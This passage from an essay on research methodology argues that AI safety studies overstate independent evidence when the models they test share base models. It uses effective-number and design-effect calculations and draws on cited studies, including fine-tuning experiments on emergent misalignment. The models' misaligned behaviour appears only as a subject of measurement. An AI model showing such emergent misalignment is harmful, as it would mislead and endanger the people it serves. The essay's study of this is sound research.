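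Biologists have had the same problem for decades with cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow and share. HeLa, a fast-growing line from a cervical cancer, often contaminates other lines and replaces them. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles about misidentified cells and estimated that half a million other papers cite them. *Cell line authentication* reports that at least 216 (5.2%) of the 4,138 human cell lines checked in 747 manuscripts were misidentified, and HeLa was the contaminant in 44.4% of those cases. The true rate may be higher, because a quarter of the lines never got valid documents.

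A single mislabelled dish of HeLa cells causes three errors: the paper credits its result to the wrong cells, HeLa's use goes unrecorded, and the literature seems to cover more kinds of cells than it does. With AI models the mistake is usually milder, because the paper names the derivative model correctly and omits only its base model.

### The argument that confidence is too high

The case for worrying about this has three premises:

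1. Some safety findings depend on the base model.
2. Safety studies cluster on a few base models.
3. Readers treat models with different names as independent tests.

If all three are true, readers are more confident in some safety findings than the evidence justifies.

The first premise is true of some findings, but nobody knows what fraction. Subliminal learning is much stronger between models with the same starting weights, and random rewards raised Qwen's mathematics scores but not those of the first Llama and OLMo models tested. Other findings appeared in every base model tested or depended more on post-training than on the base model.

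A critic might accept this and still consider the undercount minor, because many people read safety research to learn about closed frontier models, and a result from open-weight models may not transfer to those however many base models it covers. This is largely correct. Schreiber and Goldstein could test only one closed model, GPT-4o, because Anthropic and Google don't offer fine-tuning through their APIs. Newer models may also differ from older ones. Of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the two most recent were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment, although release date didn't predict the order of the others.

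An accurate count of base models helps readers judge how serious the transfer problem is, though it doesn't solve it. If a result changes between Qwen and Llama, it is weak evidence about how a closed model will behave. A result that holds across eight unrelated base models is stronger evidence, but still not enough to rely on.

### How concentrated the evidence is

The second premise needs a measure of concentration. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the studied models that come from each base model, then

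effective number of base models = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties. Suppose ten named models come from four base models, with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares add up to 0.42, so the effective number of base models is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The set is as concentrated as if it came from 2.4 equally common base models.

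The effective number of models can also be calculated from the number of related pairs, with the same result. If r pairs in a set of n models share a base, the effective number is n²/(n + 2r). Zhu and colleagues have 21 models and 69 related pairs, which gives 441/159, or about 2.8.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports results for 23 open-weight models and sorts them into ten lineages. No lineage has more than three models, so the effective number of lineages is 9.3.

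| Set of models | Named models | Base models | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AuditBench*, main results | 56 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Invented example | 10 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 21 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 13 | 9 | 8.0 |
| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | 23 | 10 | 9.3 |

These examples show how much the measure can vary, but they don't show what is typical. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many derivatives because they needed related pairs to test.

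The result also depends on how one groups the models. Fourteen of the 23 models in the last row are Qwen3 models of six sizes. Grouping by family instead of base model lowers the effective number from 9.3 to 2.4. Grouping by base model is right if a finding depends on inherited weights, but the lower figure is more accurate if the finding depends on a developer's data and methods, because Alibaba probably used similar data and methods for all six sizes.

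Many papers already test several model families, which is an obvious objection to the second premise, but some of them count related models as separate families. Li and colleagues compared 13 families in their study of jailbreaks, but they counted DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models as a separate family. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), on the downsides of safety training in different languages, uses "four widely used model families", two of which are Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Its four base models come from only three developers.

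Testing several base models in each paper also doesn't guarantee variety across the field, since a hundred papers could all test the same four.

An undercount can mislead even if it is equal for every family. Missing half the uses of every base model would leave the shares, and therefore the effective number, unchanged, but it would hide how many papers a flaw in a base model could affect. A model that seemed to underlie 100 papers would really underlie 200. Equal undercounts are also unlikely, because some families are easier to find than others.

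Overcounting may be the larger error in some records. Citation counts include papers that only discuss a model, so they could make safety research look more concentrated than it is. Failing to record a model used as a grader also makes research look more concentrated if the grader's base model is rare, but less concentrated if it is common. The direction of the net error is unknown without a sample of papers traced to their base models.

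So no one has directly measured the second premise for safety papers. The best indirect evidence is Qwen's large share of new derivatives, but that share includes uploads for every purpose. Clustering is likely, but its strength is still unknown.

### How much weight related results carry

The effective number of base models treats two derivatives of the same base as if they were one model, and models with different bases as if they had nothing in common. Both assumptions are too simple. The *design effect*, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from the same household, allows for partial similarity:

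design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. For 20 results in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 results are equivalent to about 6.7 independent ones. They would be equivalent to 20 if ρ were 0 and to four if ρ were 1.

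Nobody has measured ρ for safety findings in general. Schreiber and Goldstein's study includes four pairs of models with a shared base, and the published scores correlate at about 0.6 within pairs. Four pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the similarity may arise because the models in each pair are the same size, but 0.5 is a plausible value.

Models with different bases can also give correlated results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes carried the weight of

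9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Only two of the 36 pairs of models came from the same developer, so shared developers can't explain much of this.

Other panels give similar figures. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models searching for cryptography-related software packages counted as about 1.6. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that sixteen models counted as 1.7 on questions without a single correct answer, but it used a different measure, on which one model's repeated answers to the same case already count as 1.43. Agreement on such questions isn't necessarily an error, so the second result is weaker evidence of shared faults.

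The design effect can also include correlation between base models. Suppose the 20 results come from four base models as before, and results from different bases have a correlation of 0.2. Each result shares a base with four others and has a different base from the remaining 15, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.2 = 6. The 20 results are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. In this example, ignoring the similarity between base models would be about as serious as ignoring the derivatives.

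This partly supports the objection that testing several families is enough, because it shows that even a perfect count of base models wouldn't make the results independent. But using models from different developers seems to help. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, compared all ten possible trios from a panel of five graders. The two most accurate trios each combined graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while trios with two graders from one developer ranked lower. One of the lower trios included the older GPT-4o, so grader quality may explain part of the difference.

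To separate real dependence from ordinary agreement, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives more weight to failures that models share on easy tasks, because independent models should rarely fail the same easy task. A similar test on safety questions could supply the missing value of ρ.

Climate scientists have worked on this for longer. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 climate models, some of which came from the same research center or shared code. They calculated how strongly each pair's errors were correlated and took the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the resulting matrix. Their estimate is

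(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which is the effective-number formula with eigenvalues in place of counts. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models are related. By this method the 24 models counted as about 7.5, and a second method gave about 9. Both figures leave out the errors that all the models had in common. With those included, the first method gave only three to four.

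Pennell and Reichler warn that treating such models as independent leads to overconfident predictions. Duplicates can also shift the prediction itself. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated a 72% chance that warming would exceed 2 °C under a middling emissions scenario using 13 selected climate models, and an 85% chance using all 24 available models. The larger set included extra variants of the two models with the strongest effect from carbon dioxide. An average over safety results could shift in the same way if it included six derivatives of one unusually vulnerable base model.

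Duplicates don't always change a result much. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) used scores from 148 models to estimate how many independent abilities a set of benchmarks measures. Keeping only the best model from each of 96 families lowered the estimate from 4.80 to 4.33. But the study grouped models by the first part of their names, so a renamed derivative would still have counted as a separate family.

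### Whether readers allow for this

The third premise also lacks direct measurement, as nobody seems to have asked safety researchers how much weight they give to agreement between related models. The nearest evidence comes from psychology. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister, Ransom and colleagues showed 78 American adults 60 claims, most of them with four social media posts that all took the same side. Sometimes the posts cited four different sources, and sometimes they all cited the same one. On average, separate sources persuaded participants slightly more, but most individuals showed no clear sensitivity to the difference. Researchers with statistical training may do better, especially when a paper states which models are related.

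Some published papers treat models as independent. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of how language models treat different writing systems, found similar biases in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. The paper calls these "four independent LLM families" and concludes that the bias doesn't come from one model's training pipeline. That conclusion is reasonable, but the four models may have learned the bias from the same web pages, so their agreement can't be counted as four separate confirmations.

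The assumption that models are independent can also be built into a formula. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across fifteen models. This matches the usual approximation, 1/√(15 − 1), which assumes independent observations. If similarities between the models reduced the fifteen to the equivalent of eight independent models, the standard error would be 1/√7, or about 0.38.

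Advice on statistics may not prompt researchers to check whether their models are related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how to allow for clusters of related questions, but not clusters of related models. That is appropriate for deciding which of six particular models scores highest, but it isn't enough to support a claim about language models in general.

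These examples make the third premise plausible, but they don't show how common the mistake is. The argument therefore justifies checking which base models a general claim is based on, but not lowering confidence in every safety finding by a fixed amount.

### One study counted both ways

Whether a correction matters depends on the kind of claim. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that some model can do something from claims about models in general. Duplicates do no harm to the first kind, since one sound example is enough, but they make the sample needed for the second kind look larger than it is.

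Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment includes both kinds of claim. Their 12 open-weight models come from eight base models, and GPT-4o adds a ninth. The table compares a count by model with a count by base model. A base model counts as showing the effect if any model built on it did. For the last row, the scores of models with the same base were averaged.

| Result | By model | By base model |
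|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, effect in both training runs | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Open-weight, effect in at least one run | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Correlation between size and effect, with GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The conclusion that emergent misalignment isn't limited to GPT-4o would still hold if every duplicate were removed, because the two open-weight models that showed it in both runs come from different developers and are built on different base models.

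The 17% in the paper's abstract isn't a reliable estimate of how common the effect is. Counting by base model raises it to 25%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 65% even if the eight base models were a random sample. They weren't, because the team chose well-known models that it could fine-tune. The claim that most open-weight models never showed the effect doesn't hold either, because half of the base models showed it at least once.

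Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 with model size, but their published scores give 0.79, so they may have calculated it differently. Averaging the scores within each base model leaves nine points and slightly strengthens the correlation. Without DeepSeek and GPT-4o, however, it falls to 0.66 across seven base models, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. The main weakness of this result is the shortage of large models with different bases, rather than the duplicates.
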